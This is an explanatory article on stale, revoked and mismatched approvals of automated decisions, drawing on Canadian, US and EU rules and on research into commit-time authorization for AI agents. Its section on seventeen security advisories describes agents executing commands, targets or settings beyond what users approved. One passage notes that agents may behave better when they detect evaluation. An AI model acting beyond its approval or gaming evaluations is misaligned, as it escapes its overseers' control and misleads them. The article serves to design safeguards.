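# When an approval of an automated decision must be reviewed again, withdrawn or escalated

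## What it means to approve an automated decision

An automated decision is one that software makes or helps a person make, such as whether a claimant must repay a benefit, a buyer gets a refund, or a message may leave the company. Many need approval before they take effect. An approval is a decision by someone with authority that an automated system may take a stated action or class of actions. The approver is the person or body that makes this decision, and the scope is the actions, targets, amounts and period that the approval covers.

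People usually approve an automated decision before it takes effect, sometimes weeks before. An official signs off a batch of payments on Monday, and the bank moves the money on Friday. If a fact behind the approval changes on Wednesday, the approval becomes stale. Programs can still find it on record, but the official might not give it again. Public authorities and computer-security engineers have long dealt with stale approvals. The problem has spread since AI agents, programs that choose their own steps towards a user's goal, began to send messages, buy goods and change software under approvals that people gave earlier.

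*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, uses "approval" more narrowly, for the explicit confirmation with which a user or reviewer permits a sensitive operation. It calls the wider delegation of authority to an agent a "grant". The difference hardly matters for staleness, because both rest on facts that can change.

### Systems, classes of actions and single actions

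The broadest approval covers a whole system. Canada's federal departments are subject to the Treasury Board's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which applies to technology that assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers. Under the rules in force before 24 June 2025, a department filled in a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, whose score placed the system at one of four levels, from little or no impact (Level I) to very high impact (Level IV). The deputy head, the department's most senior civil servant, had to approve the operation of a Level III system before it went into production. A Level IV system needed approval from the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers. The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025, partly to strengthen senior-level accountability, according to its *Progress on AI in government*.

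Levels I and II need no approval to operate, which exempts some systems that many people would expect a minister to approve. One of them sorts recalculations of Employment Insurance, the Canadian unemployment benefit. New employment records and other changes have produced about 300,000 recalculations a year since 2013, and over 1.7 million during the pandemic. Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* describes a machine-learning model that predicts whether a recalculation would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged, so that the programme can close the no-change cases and give officers the rest. The department reports that the model identifies no-change claims accurately 90% of the time. In the worst case it describes, the model classifies a claim as no-change when the claimant is due a higher rate. The assessment rated the system Level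 I, and the results sheet lists approval to operate as "None". *How we use advanced analytics, automation and other technologies to improve services* still lists the model among the systems the department uses.

The guidance in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* says departments must review, approve and update their assessments on a schedule, and also when a system's functions or scope change. This approval covers the description of the system, and it is required even where nobody has to approve the system itself.

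A standing approval covers a class of future actions without listing each one, such as issuing all refunds under 50 euros without human review. According to eBay's *Setting up your return policy*, sellers on the online marketplace can have some returns accepted and refunded automatically while handling others by hand, and can limit automatic approval to returns whose total refund cost is below a set sum. That single decision authorizes every later refund under the limit, quite possibly including refunds for goods the seller did not yet stock when making it.

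The narrowest approval names one action. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), which Google introduced for purchases by AI agents, has a record for this, the Cart Mandate. As PayPal describes it, the merchant signs the cart to guarantee fulfilment and the user signs it to approve the purchase. Other goods or another price would make another cart. (Newer specification text from AP2 has a Checkout Mandate and a Payment Mandate, one for what the user buys and one for the payment.)

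In practice these kinds overlap. AP2 also defines an Intent Mandate, which holds the conditions under which an agent may buy something while the user is away. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* gives two of Google's examples. A shopper tells an agent to buy a jacket in a certain colour if the price falls below a threshold; a concert-goer sets detailed rules, and the agent generates the cart mandate itself when the tickets go on sale. The jacket instruction covers one purchase but leaves the price and date open, so it falls between a single approval and a standing one. The ticket purchase gets its own record, but the only human decision behind that record is the earlier, general one. Santos-Grueiro's *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) studies approvals that lapse before an agent acts on them. It takes a similar approach to an "Allow Always" rule,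 which can authorise an action only if the service behind it derives a separate claim for that exact action from a recorded scope.

It matters which of these somebody has approved, because that determines how many cases a mistake can affect. Hofmann (2021), in *An Introduction to Automated Decision Making (ADM) and Cyber-Delegation*, a paper on EU public law, distinguishes the rule-like character of a decision system from the individual decisions that officials make with its help. In his account, legislation authorises executive rules, the rules govern single cases, and decision software generally replaces or supplements the rules. A false premise at that level affects every case the system handles, whereas one behind a single shopping cart affects only that purchase. An approval at one level also cannot replace an approval at another. At Levels III and IV of the Canadian scheme, a human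 must still make the final decision in each case, however senior the person who approved the system.

### The parties

The approver authorizes the decision, and a system operator configures and runs the software. A clerk, print shop, payments program or AI agent then carries out the action. The person affected usually had no say in the approval. For the Employment Insurance model, for example, the department consulted its own data, policy, legal, communications and privacy staff, but answered "No" when asked about consulting anyone outside the federal government. Claimants can still challenge a decision through a recourse process.

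When AI agents carry out an action, several programs share the work. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, sort the parties into five layers: the human user, the operator who deploys the agent, an orchestrator agent that plans the work, the sub-agents it starts, and the tool endpoints (databases, mail servers, payment interfaces) where the effects occur. Authority should narrow as it passes down the layers, and every action should trace back to a person who delegated it. Their top layer groups human users with "data subjects", which suits a personal assistant, whose user is usually the person whose data is at stake, but fits a benefits agency poorly, because a claimant whose payments are about to shrink is a data subject who has delegated nothing.

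The party that supplies the facts is also involved, but it is easy to overlook because it has no authority over the approval. For example, a tax office that corrects an income record does not approve or withdraw anything at the benefits agency, and it may not know that an approval there depends on its data.

### From proposal to effect

Zhou and Zhang use the example of an assistant that writes a report from approved records, gets it reviewed and sends it to a designated recipient. For the sending step, the assistant proposes to mail a specific report to a specific contact, and the reviewer approves. The assistant then prepares the action by building the message, attaching the file and queuing the message. The action commits when the mail service transmits the message. An action's commit point is the last moment at which the system can still hold it back (Santos-Grueiro calls this a "commit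 boundary"). Afterwards the recipient forwards the report, quotes its figures or signs a contract because of it. These are downstream actions, which people or machines take because of the approved decision.

A change of mind has less effect at each later stage. Anyone can discard a proposal, but stopping a queued message requires an instruction to whoever runs the queue, and nobody can take back information once the recipient has it. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, describe the same pattern for agent tasks. An accepted task may already have entries in a durable queue, an executing task may have passed credentials to other programs, and a completing task may be about to make the commit that somebody wants to prevent. Sometimes nobody knows which stage an action has reached. If the mail service never acknowledges the message, the assistant cannot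 tell whether the report was sent.

Standing approvals also reverse the first two steps. The eBay seller has approved a refund before any buyer has asked for one.

Part of the delay between approval and effect is ordinary administration. Printers work in batches, payment files close days ahead, and people get notice before money leaves their accounts. Sometimes the approver wants the delay, as with the shopper waiting for the jacket to get cheaper. Engineers also add some of it deliberately. *ZeroGate* (2026), a design for the software that runs AI agents, has the system record a short-lived approval for a concrete action ahead of time. A team that finishes a report before its release hour already knows the final file, the destination and the account that will send it, so it has little reason to collect all the permissions at the last second. Preparing the approval early makes the final step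 faster, but it also means the approval is older when the action is committed. In the measurements, prepared batches had a longer average lifecycle at every level of concurrency, because the preparation and the wait for the batch still take time.

Long-running AI agents widen the gap further. After a user sets a goal and leaves, the agent may start remote subtasks, schedule jobs, make reservations and give credentials to other programs. Zhu and Wang point out that these can all outlast the process that launched them. The agent also revises its plan as results come in, so the action it finally commits may differ from what the approver had in mind. Santos-Grueiro examined seventeen security advisories from three agent products in use, all for flaws that have since been fixed. In twelve, the approval had never covered what the agent executed. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after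 a change in the policy or in the facts it depended on, such as a rewritten script. Two toolkits for building agents, LangChain and the OpenHands SDK, also ran approved calls without rechecking the approval or the state of the outside world. The advisories establish that the failure happens in real products, but they don't measure how often.

### A batch of repayment decisions

The following case is an invention, and its figures stay the same wherever it returns.

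On 1 March a benefits agency approves 1,000 repayment decisions, which its software has computed from version 7 of its income data. Each decision leads to a letter to the claimant and to a deduction from later payments. On 20 March the tax office issues version 8 of the data, which changes 140 of the records. The work has by then reached several different stages:

| Item | Where it is on 20 March | Commit point |
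|---|---|---|
| 600 letters | Sent to claimants | Already past |
| 300 letters | In a print contractor's queue | When the contractor posts them |
| 100 letters | Unissued, still at the agency | When they go into the post |
| 1,000 deduction instructions | With the payments service | 28 March, when its file locks |

Deductions start on 1 April. The agency is both the approver and the system operator here. The print contractor and the payments service carry out the actions. The tax office caused the problem but has no authority over any part of the process.

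The agency signed once, but its approval names 1,000 actions and is not a standing approval, so the agency can in principle treat some of the actions differently from the rest. Each decision has two commit points, one for the letter and one for the deduction. On 20 March, 600 letters can no longer be recalled, but all the deductions can still be stopped. Stopping the printer would not stop the deductions, because the payments service has its own copy of the instructions. It could make things worse, because 300 people could lose money in April without a letter explaining why.

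The 140 changed records may not all mean wrong decisions, because a corrected income may raise, lower or eliminate the sum a claimant owes, or leave it unchanged. Until someone reruns the calculation, the agency knows only for how many people its approval rests on superseded data. It also can't tell from the count who these people are. If the changes fell evenly across the batch, 84 of them would already have a letter, 42 would have one at the printer and 14 would have one still at the agency.

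The agency has eight days until the payment file locks. Must it review the approval at all, given that new data is only one of the things that can affect whether an approval still holds? Should it withdraw the approval, for everyone or only for the 140, or is it enough to take a new decision on current facts and keep the approval where it still holds? Who decides before 28 March? The tax office cannot, the print contractor and the payments service only follow instructions, and the official who signed on 1 March may not have heard of version 8.

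## What an approval depends on

The agency's approval of 1 March does not change when the tax office issues version 8 of its income data. The official's signature is still on file, and the payments service holds 1,000 instructions that match the approval. To find out whether the approval still covers the deductions, the agency needs a list of every condition that must hold when a deduction commits.

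Santos-Grueiro drew up such a list of five conditions for AI agents and called the rule "commit-time authorization", because the conditions must hold at the commit point, not only when somebody approved the action or when the agent prepared it. The conditions come from work on software that edits tickets and publishes code, but they also fit a batch of repayments fairly well.

| Condition | What must hold at the commit point | In the repayment batch on 28 March |
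|---|---|---|
| Live grant | Someone with authority has permitted this exact action, and the permission has not ended | The agency has not withdrawn its decision of 1 March |
| Current premises | The outside facts that the approval assumes are still true | The income behind each deduction is still correct |
| Completed dependencies | Whatever had to happen first has happened | The claimant's letter has gone out, if the agency's rules require notice first |
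| Exact match | The action about to commit is the approved one | The instruction names the same claimant and the same sum |
| Permitted path | The route by which the action reached this point is still open | The agency has not cancelled the payment run that carries the instruction |

In this scheme, a "grant" is the permission without the facts around it. The permitted path is probably the least familiar condition. For example, a program that directs several agents may start two attempts at one job and then cancel one. The cancelled attempt can still finish and produce an approved change, but it must not commit that change.

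The match covers what the request itself states, such as its target or amount, while premises are facts outside the request that the decision relied on. If the agency approved a deduction of 30 euros and the instruction is for 40, the match fails. If the instruction is for 30 euros but the claimant's corrected income means that she owes nothing, the match holds but a premise has failed.

Usually no single party can check all five conditions. The agency knows whether it has withdrawn its approval, the tax office knows the incomes, and the print contractor knows which letters have gone out. Under Santos-Grueiro's rule, an action does not go ahead if evidence for a condition is missing, just as if the condition had failed. This guards against actions without permission, but an outage at one office can hold up actions that everyone has properly approved.

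### One approval must meet every condition

In words, an action is covered if there is at least one approval that meets all five conditions for that action. As a formula, with x for the action and A for an approval:

> x is covered ⟺ ∃A [ Live(A, x) ∧ Current(A) ∧ Ready(A) ∧ Match(A, x) ∧ Path(A) ]

The sign ∃A means "there is an approval A such that", and ∧ means "and". Because ∃A stands in front of the whole bracket, the same approval has to satisfy everything inside it. A weaker rule would look almost the same:

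> ∃A Live(A, x) ∧ ∃B Current(B) ∧ ∃C Ready(C) ∧ …

Here A, B and C may be three different approvals. Each condition holds for some approval, and possibly no approval meets them all.

Under Santos-Grueiro's full definition, each required item must also be present exactly once, come from a party trusted for that kind of fact, and name the same approval as the others. A system's designer can leave out premises, dependencies or paths for actions that don't need them, but must always include the grant and the match.

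Under this rule, if two managers separately approve the same change and one of them withdraws, the change is still approved, because the other manager's approval is complete by itself.

Santos-Grueiro gives an example of what goes wrong under the weaker rule. A support ticket has a version number that rises with every edit. At version 7, someone gives approval 3 for a change to the ticket's status. Another edit takes the ticket to version 8, and someone gives approval 4 for the same status change at that version. The approval service later revokes approval 4 but not approval 3. An agent then asks to make the change.

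| | Is the grant live? | Is the premise current (version 8)? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval 3, for version 7 | Yes | No |
| Approval 4, for version 8 | No | Yes |

A program that checks each column separately finds a "yes" in each and allows the change, while one that checks each row finds no approval with two. The column method in effect combines parts of different approvals into a permission nobody gave, "a live approval of the change at version 8". Approval 3 was a decision about the ticket before the last edit, and approval 4 accounted for the edit but is no longer in force. This error doesn't require forgery, since both the live grant and the version number are genuine. A clerk could make the same mistake with a paper file by ticking one box for a signature from March and another for an income statement from April.

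The remedy is for every service to sign its evidence together with the identifier of the approval it belongs to. The mixed bundle then carries two identifiers, and the checking program rejects it. When Santos-Grueiro removed this check from a guard built for the LangChain toolkit, a mixed bundle got through. The check works only if the records are accurate. If someone reuses an identifier, or enters version 8 in the evidence for approval 3, the bundle looks consistent. So far this failure has appeared only in cases that Santos-Grueiro constructed, not in any of the seventeen security advisories.

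Refusing mixed bundles does not block a change that has a real approval. If approval 4 had stayed live, its row would have two "yes" entries and the change could go ahead on approval 4 alone.

A simpler failure occurs when the approval changes but the ticket doesn't. Suppose somebody revokes the only approval while the ticket stays at version 7. Many web services compare version numbers before they accept a change, so that one user doesn't overwrite another's edit. Here the version numbers match, so the service makes the change without a valid approval.

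### Expired, revoked, stale and mismatched approvals

The problems with these approvals have different causes, and different people are in a position to notice them. Calling all of the approvals "invalid", as people often do, hides these differences.

An approval has expired when its end date has passed. Anyone with the record and a calendar can tell. (Santos-Grueiro lists expiry among the premises, and the logic works either way, but an end date differs from other premises in that the approver chooses it in advance.)

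An approval is revoked when someone with authority ends it, even if the facts and the action have not changed. Checking incomes or ticket versions will not reveal the revocation, so whoever is about to act has to be told about it.

A stale approval looks valid on record because it is in date, nobody has revoked it, and the action matches the one approved. The problem is in the tax office's data or somewhere else that the person holding the approval has no particular reason to check.

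The only problem with a mismatched approval may be that it is for something else. In Santos-Grueiro's example, an agent uses a live approval for ticket 42 on ticket 99. Neither ticket has changed, and the mismatch can occur even if no time has passed.

An approval can have several of these defects, and one often leads to another, as when an official revokes an approval because it has become stale. On 20 March the agency's approval is stale for at least some of the 1,000 claimants. Because it has no other defect, staff at the payments service would find nothing wrong with it.

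Revoked and stale approvals tend to cause harm in the same way. A program checks that everything is in order, something changes, and the program then acts on the result of the check. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use failure. The check was correct when the program made it, so a more careful check at the same moment would not have helped. A second check just before the action shortens the gap but does not close it, unless the check and the action form one indivisible step. The agency's gap between signature and payment file is 27 days, which is long by the standards of computer security but normal for a benefits office.

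A mismatch needs a different remedy. Somebody has to compare what is about to happen with what the approver permitted, and the approval must be specific enough to show whether the two match.

### Seventeen security advisories from three products

Both kinds of trouble appear in the seventeen advisories (vendors' public notices of flaws) that Santos-Grueiro collected. Thirteen concern the agent OpenClaw, two the code editor Cursor, and two the coding agent Claude Code. Each had to name a fixed version, an approval or similar rule, and a lasting effect outside what that approval or rule allowed. Santos-Grueiro left out forged approvals, errors in reading commands, and actions that ran with no approval.

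In twelve cases nothing changed between approval and action. The product simply did something else:

- In six, it ran a different command, or the approved command with arguments that the approval did not cover or the screen had not shown.
- In four, it acted in another folder or on another machine.
- The other two involved different environment settings and a different version of a plugin.

In the remaining five, the approval stayed in effect after something changed. In three of them, an outside fact changed: the contents of a script, the program a name referred to, or the folder a link led to. In the fourth, somebody edited a configuration entry after the user approved it. In the fifth, the operator tightened its policy while an approved action waited in a queue, and the action still ran.

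The vendors filed four of these five under the standard catalogue entry for time-of-check to time-of-use failures, and none of the twelve. This is consistent with how the twelve failed, since rereading the approval just before the action would not have helped if its record was too vague to rule out what the product was about to do. Seven of the seventeen fixes made the product record more of what the user had approved, or show the user more before they approved it.

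The split between twelve and five should not be taken as a general ratio, since one product accounts for most of the sample and the classification is Santos-Grueiro's own. A language model independently coded the notices and agreed on 18 of 21 decisions about which to include. The split still suggests that a team worried about outdated approvals should first make sure its approvals say precisely enough what they permit.

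### Evidence that is valid but no longer applies

Some of an approval's premises are plain facts, such as a ticket's version, and others are test results. An organisation lets a system act alone because somebody measured how well it performs, but that measurement can stop supporting the approval even if it is still true.

Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, separates two properties that a piece of evidence needs. It is valid if it is authentic and still in date. It is applicable if present conditions fall within those under which somebody obtained it. Only evidence with both properties can support an agent's authority:

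> usable(e) ⟺ Valid(e, now) ∧ Applicable(e, present conditions)

The main example is an agent that trades shares. Its owner lets it place live orders by itself because of tests that assumed market volatility would stay below one limit and liquidity above another. A severe disruption pushes both past their limits. The agent's model, strategy and credentials haven't changed, and the test report is still accurate for the conditions it assumed, but the market no longer meets those conditions.

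Shajari built a prototype that reacts to such changes and tried it with a simulated broker. In normal conditions, the agent could place live orders of up to $10,000 by itself, under a $30,000 ceiling set by its owner. When the market entered a state that the tests had not covered, the prototype withdrew the agent's permission to trade live. The agent could still propose simulated orders of up to $1,000, which a human had to approve. When the market returned to normal, the evidence applied again and the prototype restored the agent's authority, without any change to the agent, the policy or the test results.

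The 90% accuracy figure for Canada's Employment Insurance model may be correct for the claims on which the department measured it and still be a poor guide to claims made under new benefit rules. The same problem arises when the system itself changes, as with agents that modify themselves. After an agent rewrites its 17th configuration into an 18th, a test of the 17th remains valid but describes a configuration that is no longer running.

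Even evidence that passes both tests can mislead, because an agent that can tell when it is being evaluated might behave better then than in real use. Shajari acknowledges this and leaves it outside the model.

Shajari calls a change relevant to an authorisation if it could affect the evidence, a policy condition or the approval of a particular action. After a relevant change, the system must evaluate again. Only the new evaluation can establish whether the change is "authority-material", Shajari's term for a change that alters what the agent is permitted to do. The size of a change is a poor guide to whether it is relevant or authority-material. In one test, somebody switched the colour theme of the trading dashboard, and the agent's authority stayed the same because no evidence depended on the theme. A small change of configuration may matter a great deal if the evidence assumed the old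 settings.

In these terms, version 8 of the income data is relevant to all 140 changed records, but it alters the outcome only where recalculating gives a different sum.

In Shajari's terms, a change is authority-material only if it alters "what is permitted", meaning the agent's general authority. A change can therefore block a single approved action without being authority-material. Suppose an agent may place orders of up to $10,000, and a particular order for $8,000 also needs clearance from the compliance department. If compliance gives the clearance and then withdraws it, that order must not go ahead. But the agent's general limit is the same, so the change counts as relevant but not authority-material. Shajari describes this case but did not test it. The prototype tests cover changes that did not matter at all and changes that altered the agent's general authority. They rely on a list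 of dependencies that Shajari wrote for them, so they show that the logic works as designed, but not whether anyone could write such a list for a real trading desk.

### The argument from failed premises

Underneath both designs is an argument that applies to officials with paper files as much as to AI agents:

1. An approval is a judgement that an action may go ahead in certain described circumstances.
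2. If those circumstances fail, the judgement no longer covers the action.
3. An action needs a judgement that covers it.

When a premise fails, the approval therefore lapses, and the action needs a new decision before it can proceed. Unlike withdrawal, a lapse doesn't require a person or institution to do anything. A lapsed approval can stay on record for months while programs continue to act under it.

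The third step has the most support from existing practice. Surapani and colleagues apply to AI agents the old security principle of complete mediation, under which a system checks every attempted access at the point of use instead of relying on a broad credential issued at the start. They argue that an agent's credential does not show that the right person has authorised this action, within the intended scope and in the present context. But the principle only concerns when to check, and it presupposes that a judgement can stop covering an action. The first two steps have to establish that, and each faces a serious objection.

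**Approvers never list all their premises.** The official who signed on 1 March did not write down that the claimants were alive, that the law on overpayments would stay in force or that the payments service would deduct each sum only once. The first step is true of very few approvals if only written circumstances count. But nobody can tell when an approval has lapsed if we also count everything the official took for granted.

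Unwritten premises seem to count too. If a claimant dies on 10 March, the decision to deduct money from her April payment has lost its basis, even if nobody wrote "provided she is alive". A reasonable test is whether the approver would have wanted to decide again on learning the new fact. This test gives a clear answer in many cases, but people will disagree about others, roughly as they do about the permissions they give each other. So the first step holds if "described" includes what any competent approver would obviously have assumed.

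Software can't apply that test by itself. Santos-Grueiro excludes from the guarantee any fact that the designers failed to declare, and gives a machine-checked counterexample in which an incomplete policy lets a forbidden action through a flawless final check. Three of the seventeen advisories look like real instances of this. A user who approves a script presumably assumes that its contents will stay the same, but the product was not designed to check them. Shajari's prototype also cannot react to a change that nobody has observed. An automatic check enforces only part of what an approval depends on, so somebody has to be responsible for the rest.

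**Trivial changes would void every approval.** Circumstances always change a little, so the second step might seem to end every approval within minutes. Santos-Grueiro found a mild form of this problem. One set of tests tied each approval to the version number of a whole ticket, and the guard refused sixteen changes by five AI models after edits to a field that had not been read. In another case, the models submitted two approved changes to one ticket together. The first change raised the version number, which made the approval of the second stale, although the approver had accepted both.

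These refusals happen because the circumstances are recorded as a version number, which can change even when the facts that mattered to the approver haven't. In a separate comparison, nine harmless actions failed when the guard relied on counters for an entire service, and all nine passed when the evidence covered only facts about the action itself. A premise can also be a range. The trading agent's approval assumed volatility below a limit, so changes in volatility below that limit don't affect the approval.

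The second step is therefore sound if "those circumstances" means the ones on which the judgement rested. But someone has to identify them, which brings back the previous difficulty. A broad premise stops harmless actions, while a narrow one allows actions that should have been stopped because of a fact someone forgot to include. The second error may be tolerable for a change to a support ticket, but it probably isn't for a deduction from a poor household's income. Legal tests of "significant" change involve the same choice for whole systems.

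**Standing approvals are meant to cover cases the approver did not foresee.** An eBay seller who accepts all refunds under 50 euros does so to avoid thinking about each one. If the third step requires a separate judgement about every refund, it rules out standing approvals.

A judgement about a class of actions covers every action in the class, including those nobody had in mind. The "Allow Always" rule works this way, since the service derives the evidence for each action from the recorded scope. But the seller's judgement does not obviously cover a change in the conditions that made the general rule sensible. The seller may have reasoned that checking small refunds costs more than the occasional false claim. If a group of fraudsters then discovers the limit and files 400 claims in a weekend, every refund is within scope, but the reason for not checking them no longer holds.

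An approver can decide in advance what should happen when a premise fails, and the approval then covers that case too. Shajari ran the same market disruption under two policies. The cautious one ended live trading and cut the order limit to $1,000, while the other still allowed live orders of up to $5,000. Both owners had the same evidence, which no longer applied, but the second had already accepted some trading in untested markets. How much a standing approval covers therefore depends on which risks the approver knowingly accepted, and an owner who never considered a crash can hardly be said to have agreed to trade through one.

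How much of the benefits agency's approval still holds depends on how the agency describes the premise of 1 March. If the premise is that version 7 is the current data, the approval has lapsed for all 1,000 deductions. If it is that each claimant's income is as version 7 gives it, the approval has lapsed for 140 and still covers the other 860. The second description is closer to what the official judged, since each sum depends on one person's income. But until the agency compares the two versions, it cannot tell the payments service which instructions are still valid. Under Santos-Grueiro's rule about missing evidence, none of the 1,000 deductions could go ahead before then.

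## Which changes should trigger a new review

The agency can find out which deductions its approval still covers by comparing versions 7 and 8 of the income data. But an approval can lapse without anyone noticing, so something has to prompt the comparison. A trigger is an event, date or measured threshold that requires someone to review an approval again. The approval may well remain in place after that review.

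### Dates, events and thresholds

With a date trigger, the approver reviews the approval on a fixed day or at a fixed interval, whether or not anything has changed. The main advantage is that nobody has to notice a change first. In US federal computer security, for example, a senior "authorizing official" accepts the risk of running each system. *Special Publication 800-37, Revision 2* (2018), the framework for these decisions from the US standards institute NIST, allows the official to grant an "ongoing authorization". Rise8's *Ongoing Authorization*, a playbook for software teams, recommends a signed memorandum that gives a review frequency instead of an end date. At each review, the official decides whether the risk is still acceptable.

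Scheduled reviews don't catch a change until the next review date. If reviews fall on 1 January and 1 July, an approval that goes stale on 2 January stays stale until July. Fixed dates also force people to review approvals when nothing has changed, which is a reason to schedule reviews less often. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Third Review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* proposed reviewing the directive every two years instead of every six months, and letting the government's Chief Information Officer request extra reviews in between. The proposal covered the directive and not the systems it governs, but the same approach could apply to approvals, with fewer scheduled reviews and extra ones triggered by events.

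An event trigger starts a review when something specific happens, such as the release of a new data version. It can work within minutes, but only if someone has listed the event and the reviewer hears that it happened. It misses gradual change, such as fraudsters slowly learning where a refund limit lies, because nothing happens on any single day that a person would report.

The people who decide whether an event requires a new review are often the ones who would have to do it. Walter Houser complains about this in OWASP's *NIST SP 800 37r1 FPD Appendix F* (2009), a wiki page of comments on a draft of NIST's framework. Until then, NIST had let agencies decide which changes were significant. According to Houser, many concluded that no change ever was, largely to avoid a new authorization. He expected that a fixed list of examples could also backfire, because agencies might put off useful upgrades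 that were on it. This is one person's account, but the incentive is plausible.

A threshold trigger starts a review when a measurement crosses a limit, for example when more than 5% of decisions turn out to be wrong. It can catch gradual change even when nobody knows the cause. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a consultation draft, would have had departments record complaints, unexpected impacts and cases in which staff overrode the system, and use these records to find and correct problems. Departments could also set thresholds for the number of such records, although the draft doesn't specify any.

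Thresholds cannot detect changes in things nobody measures, and they react late if the outcome takes months to appear. They can also miss a serious failure in a small group. Suppose a system is right in 90% of cases, and its accuracy then falls to 50% for a tenth of claimants. Overall accuracy falls only to 86%, so an alarm set at 85% would not go off.

Thresholds also fire when nothing is wrong. As an illustration, suppose an agency tests its data every week for drift, meaning a shift away from the data on which it approved the system. Each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The chance of at least one in a year is

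> 1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 93%

and the agency should expect about 2.6 of them. The calculation assumes that nothing has really changed, that 5% is the true rate and that the weeks are independent. If each test uses the last three months of data, neighbouring weeks share most of their records and false alarms come in clusters. The expected number is still 2.6, but more years pass without any. Testing ten measures instead of one, on the other hand, makes a false alarm in the year practically certain.

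To bring the yearly chance down to 5%, the agency would have to cut the weekly rate to about 0.1%, and the test would then miss more real drift. The agency could instead start a review only after two alarms in a row. Under the same assumptions, this reduces the yearly chance to about 11% but delays the review by at least a week. A week's delay is harmless for a system that will run for years, but it uses up most of the time available for a payment file that locks in eight days.

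### What can change

Choosing the events for a list is easier if one asks what each change alters, because different people find out about different kinds.

| What changed | Example | Who probably knows first |
|---|---|---|
| The system | A supplier replaces the model | The developer or operator |
| Its data | The tax office corrects incomes | The supplier of the data |
| Its use | A department applies the system to a second benefit | The managers of the programme |
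| The affected population | Self-employed people become eligible | Policy staff, or nobody in particular |
| The law | Parliament changes how officials calculate overpayments | Legal staff |
| The approver's authority | The official who signed loses the power to approve | The head of the institution |

For AI agents, Shajari counts the model, prompt, tools, configuration, stored memory, learned skills and any sub-agents as part of the system. Agents that modify themselves may rewrite several of these as they work, and a list of review triggers that includes only updates installed by a person would miss those changes.

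A change of population is easy to confuse with a change of data. If the tax office corrects 140 incomes, the people are the same and only their records have changed, so fresh data solves the problem. If self-employed people join the scheme, each record may be correct, but the agency measured the system's accuracy on other people, and fresh data doesn't fix that.

People listing review triggers most often omit changes in the approver's authority. NIST's framework includes a new authorizing official among the events that can prompt a review. The new official reviews the existing decision and, if the risk is acceptable, signs an updated one and takes over responsibility. That makes sense where an approval is a named person's acceptance of risk. Most public decisions belong to an office, though, and reviewing every approval whenever an official retires would take up too much of an agency's time.

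### Four official tests of change

Governments have turned these categories into rules. In the United States, NIST's framework covers federal systems generally, and FedRAMP, which certifies cloud services for federal use, sets out its current rules in *Significant Change Notification* (2026). The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act defines a "substantial modification" in Article 3(23) and attaches a duty to it in Article 43(4). The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) controls changes to medical devices. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives the most detailed explanation of Canada's directive.

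| Regime | What counts | Who must act | Does operation continue? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal systems | A change likely to affect security or privacy substantively | The authorizing official; for cloud services, first the provider | Yes, but providers must give notice before the largest changes |
| EU AI Act | A change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose | The provider, or whoever made the change | The modified version waits for a new assessment |
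| US medical devices | A change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or a major change of intended use | The manufacturer | The old version stays on sale; the new one waits unless a plan covers it |
| Canada | A change of function or scope that could affect decisions | The department | No explicit rule on pausing |

Under FedRAMP, a provider first decides whether a change is significant. If the change would move the service into another certification class, the provider needs a new assessment. Otherwise, the provider puts the change into one of three groups. Routine recurring changes, such as ordinary patches, need no notice. Transformative changes are rare and alter the service's risk profile. All other changes are adaptive, and the provider reports them within ten business days after finishing them.

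For a transformative change, the provider tells its agency customers about the initial plan at least 30 business days before starting and about the final plan at least 10 business days before. It reports again within five business days of finishing the change and of verifying it. In an emergency, the provider can make the change first and send all of these notices later.

A provider that has given notice may proceed without permission, unless FedRAMP demands advance approval as part of a corrective action plan. An agency that objects has to use the six weeks to act on its own authorization, and if it does nothing, the change goes ahead. FedRAMP's *Significant Changes* describes an older process that expressly exempts only routine changes from review and approval by agency officials. The notice requirement has narrowed too. Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for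 2026* (2026) points out that providers once had to give 30 days' notice of any significant change. FedRAMP's *Delivering Significant Change* (2026) states that the new approach is meant to lower the burden on agencies and let the government have new capabilities sooner. Providers could adopt the new rules from 4 July 2026, and those already certified must follow them from 1 January 2027, with some grace periods.

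In FedRAMP's AI examples, the category of a change depends on where data goes. Adding a model to an already approved AI service is adaptive as long as no new service receives federal customers' data, while training on that data is transformative. This is reasonable for a security programme, but it means an agency may not learn that its cloud provider has added a model until up to ten business days afterwards. If the agency starts to use the new model for decisions about people, FedRAMP's test gives no assurance that those decisions are as good as before.

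**Canada.** The test focuses on decisions. A modification is significant if it upgrades what the system can analyse, changes which clients it affects, or applies it to a related or different service. Significant modifications do not include routine maintenance, security patches, or retraining that does not significantly affect how the system functions. The guide gives these lists for systems from before April 2020, which come under the directive only once a department modifies them significantly. For newer systems, a significant modification requires a new and updated Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and the lists are the best available indication of what "significant" means.

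The Canadian and FedRAMP tests can lead to opposite conclusions about the same event. Moving a system unchanged to cloud hosting is exempt in Canada, while FedRAMP classes a data-centre migration that moves large amounts of federal customer data as transformative. Extending a system to a new group of claimants counts as a significant change in Canada, but wouldn't under FedRAMP if the security risks stayed the same. An institution that borrows a definition of "significant change" therefore needs to check what that definition was meant to protect.

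According to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, only a new assessment can change a system's impact level. If a department put a Level II system to a more sensitive use, the system would formally stay at Level II, with that level's lighter duties, until someone completed the questionnaire again. The guide has no instruction to pause the system in the meantime. But the directive requires an assessment before a system goes into production, so a cautious department would keep the old version running and release the modified one only after finishing the new assessment.

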